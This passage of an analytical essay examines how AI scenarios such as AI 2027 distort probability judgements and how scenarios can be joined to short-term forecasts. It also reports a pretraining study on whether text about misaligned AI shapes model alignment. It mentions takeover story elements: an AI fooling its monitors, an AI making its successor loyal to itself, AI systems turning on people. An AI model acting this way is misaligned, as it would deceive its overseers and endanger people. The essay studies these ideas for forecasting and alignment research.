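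The forecasters in each group saw only one version, just as most readers see only one scenario. A reader might give "AI takes over by 2030" a 5% chance. Another who has just read about stolen weights, a 6–4 vote and an Agent-5 that fools its monitors might give that particular sequence 10%. The second reader may have learned something about how a takeover could happen. If so, her estimate for takeover in general should be well above 10%, because it could also happen in many other ways.

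Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the mistake much less often when they thought about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A scenario writer can do the same by asking how many of 1,000 futures contain the theft, and how many of those also contain the vote.

The same two psychologists used the term simulation heuristic for people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested a version of this by telling students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely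 to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the vague ones thought they were less likely to.

Trying to imagine an outcome can therefore raise or lower a reader's estimate of how likely it is. Drones surrounding a parliament are easy to picture, like the headache, while a slow loss of bargaining power is harder to picture, like the inflamed liver. Readers may overestimate the risk of a coup after reading a vivid story about one, and underestimate the risk of gradual disempowerment because they tried to picture it and failed.

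Reading several scenarios does not necessarily solve the problem. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on Canada and Japan to imagine in detail how different futures could come about, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. The most open-minded experts were affected most, because they could find a plausible path to almost anything.

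Suppose a reader of CFG's *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* gives each of its ten endings about a 20% chance. Her estimates add up to 200%, so she has to halve them on average, and cut them further if she wants to leave room for futures that CFG did not write. This makes the estimates consistent, but the stories may still have distorted their relative sizes.

### What a story can expose

The usual defence of scenarios is that vague arguments hide even worse mistakes. The AI Futures Project gives the example of retraining workers, which helped after earlier waves of automation. Anyone who writes out what happens after AI can do all office work has to say which jobs people retrain for and how soon AI can do those too. Another example is a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AI, which sounds good but may contain no plan.

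Writing a story can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own place in the world because he had reached 2026 in his essay and had to decide. He also finds that adding detail sometimes makes a future look less plausible, because he discovers a hole in the plot that he cannot fix.

This is a good defence of scenarios as a way to find mistakes and questions, but not of the probabilities. A scenario also hides how confident its writer is. The AI Futures Project admits that it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the story. Readers cannot tell which details are firm predictions and which only fill out the story, so they may spend their time arguing about the latter.

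### Joining scenarios to short-term questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the strengths of scenarios and forecasts. Planners first write several very different scenarios. They then look for near-term events that would suggest the world is moving towards one scenario rather than another, and turn these into clusters of precise questions. Forecasters answer the questions, and planners track how the answers change. After a few months, the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

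Scoblic and Tetlock's method differs from the conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues mainly in its starting point. McCaslin and colleagues started with extinction and asked experts which events would make it seem more likely, while Scoblic and Tetlock start with a range of futures and look for what separates them. The table uses invented probabilities to show how their method might work for a fast and a slow takeoff.

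| Event within six months | Chance if takeoff will be fast | Chance if takeoff will be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find an AI company making progress at three times its old rate | 60% | 15% |
| The share of American firms that use AI passes 25% | 60% | 55% |

Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance. Her estimate should rise to 73% if the evaluators report a threefold speedup and fall to 24% if they do not. News that a quarter of firms use AI should barely change it, because that news is almost equally likely with or without a fast takeoff. A vivid story might persuade her that the threefold speedup is nearly certain, but she would then lose points if it did not happen, whereas scenarios are not scored this way.

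The AI Futures Project already does part of this. In its grading post, it listed what it would track in 2026, including revenue, time horizons and studies of how much AI speeds up research. It also warned that this evidence would probably not show by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

The proposal works only if the paths separate early enough for near-term questions to show which one the world is on. This limit matters more for AI than for ordinary politics. In CFG's Take-off scenario, the two endings look the same until the AI systems turn on people, so no cluster of questions about employment or test scores would distinguish them before then.

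### Predicting something more capable than the forecaster

No superintelligence has existed yet, so forecasters have to choose other cases to compare it with, called a reference class, and their choice largely determines the forecast. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the worried group chose different reference classes, and more data about either class would not have shown which one applies.

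Scenarios are also hard to get right because a superintelligence would, by definition, think of things that their writers cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, illustrated this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Someone who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves would be at least as good at chess as he was. But an ordinary player can still confidently predict that Kasparov will beat a beginner, while knowing almost nothing about which moves he will make.

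In *AI 2027*, the biological weapons of 2030 are one such move. A biologist who proved they would not work would weaken the story but would not show that humans would win. The argument is also dangerously convenient for people who expect an AI takeover, because they can answer every objection by saying that the AI would find another way.

The chess example supports a confident forecast only because Kasparov's goal and the rules are known, and both players start with the same pieces. A chess program that starts without its queen and both rooks will lose to a good club player, even if it is far better at the game. A superintelligence might start with few chips and no robots, while people watch it. Whether it would win depends on how far skill can make up for such handicaps, which a writer has to argue separately. Its goal may also be unknown. Lifland gave the goals in *AI 2027* only a 10% or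 20% chance of being right, and a system with different goals might not try to take over.

Even without superintelligence, a writer who always picks the most likely next event produces a future that is too calm. Lifland told AXRP that his team should perhaps have sampled more wild events, but that critics could easily mock each one because that exact event would almost certainly not happen.

A set of scenarios would handle shocks better than a single one. If a writer produced ten versions and rolled dice to decide whether a war, a breakthrough or a financial crash occurred in each month, comparing them would show how often the main conclusion survives a shock. The shocks should include good luck for AI developers as well as bad, because the modellers did not foresee the acceleration of late 2026.

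### Scenarios that change what they describe

A scenario about AI may affect what it predicts, because the people it describes may read it. Some readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about losing to China, although it states near the top that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and its authors think racing leads to catastrophe.

US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. His reasoning is very close to the argument that decides the vote in the scenario's Race ending.

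Vance may well have believed this before he read *AI 2027*, since many American politicians already did. But a hurried reader could reasonably conclude from the story that America has to win, because China steals the American model, China's AI is misaligned in both endings, and the only aligned superintelligence is American. Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted the pressure to race in order to warn people about it, but such a prediction can add to the pressure.

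A scenario can also prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* helps persuade governments to stop the AI race, there may be no superintelligence by 2028, and critics will call the scenario a false alarm. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by making its newest forecasts conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition is reasonable but makes the forecasts harder to grade. OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some of their training in 2026, and if superintelligence arrives later than forecast, the forecasters could blame the pauses. To avoid seeming to make excuses, they could state in advance how long a pause would have to last to void the forecast.

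A stranger possibility is that AI systems learn from the scenarios. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and only later train it to behave well. If the text is full of AI systems that deceive people and seize power, a model might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI:

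- The first version learned from ordinary text.
- The second also received computer-written documents in which AI systems misbehave, amounting to about 1% of its training text.
- For the third, the researchers removed most of the text about AI.
- The fourth received a similar amount of documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. They based one question on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, asking whether an AI that designs its successor should make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. Some questions had matching documents among the added texts. The rest, based on textbooks, had none, so they tested whether the models applied a lesson to new situations.

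| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Extra misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make this model less aligned, since removing it lowered the share of misaligned answers on both sets of questions. The evidence against frightening stories in particular is weaker, because adding more of them raised the share by only six points, to 51%, and not at all on new questions. A model that guessed at random would give 50% misaligned answers, so 51% might reflect confusion more than a learned tendency to seek power. The fall to 9%, with a similar fall on new questions, is much harder to explain as guessing.

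All four models then went through the same training in good behaviour. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers to 34% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary model, perhaps because behaviour that a model has learned well is easier to train away. Tice and colleagues also found other ways of adding such stories that made models worse even after this training.

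The models were tiny by current standards, and the tests measured which answers they chose rather than how they acted. A much larger model might also respond differently to a long, carefully reasoned scenario than to thousands of short documents. Even if the result holds for larger models, writers need not stop publishing stories about takeover, because developers choose the training data and could add accounts of well-behaved AI themselves. Adding such accounts worked far better than removing the text about AI, and it lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.
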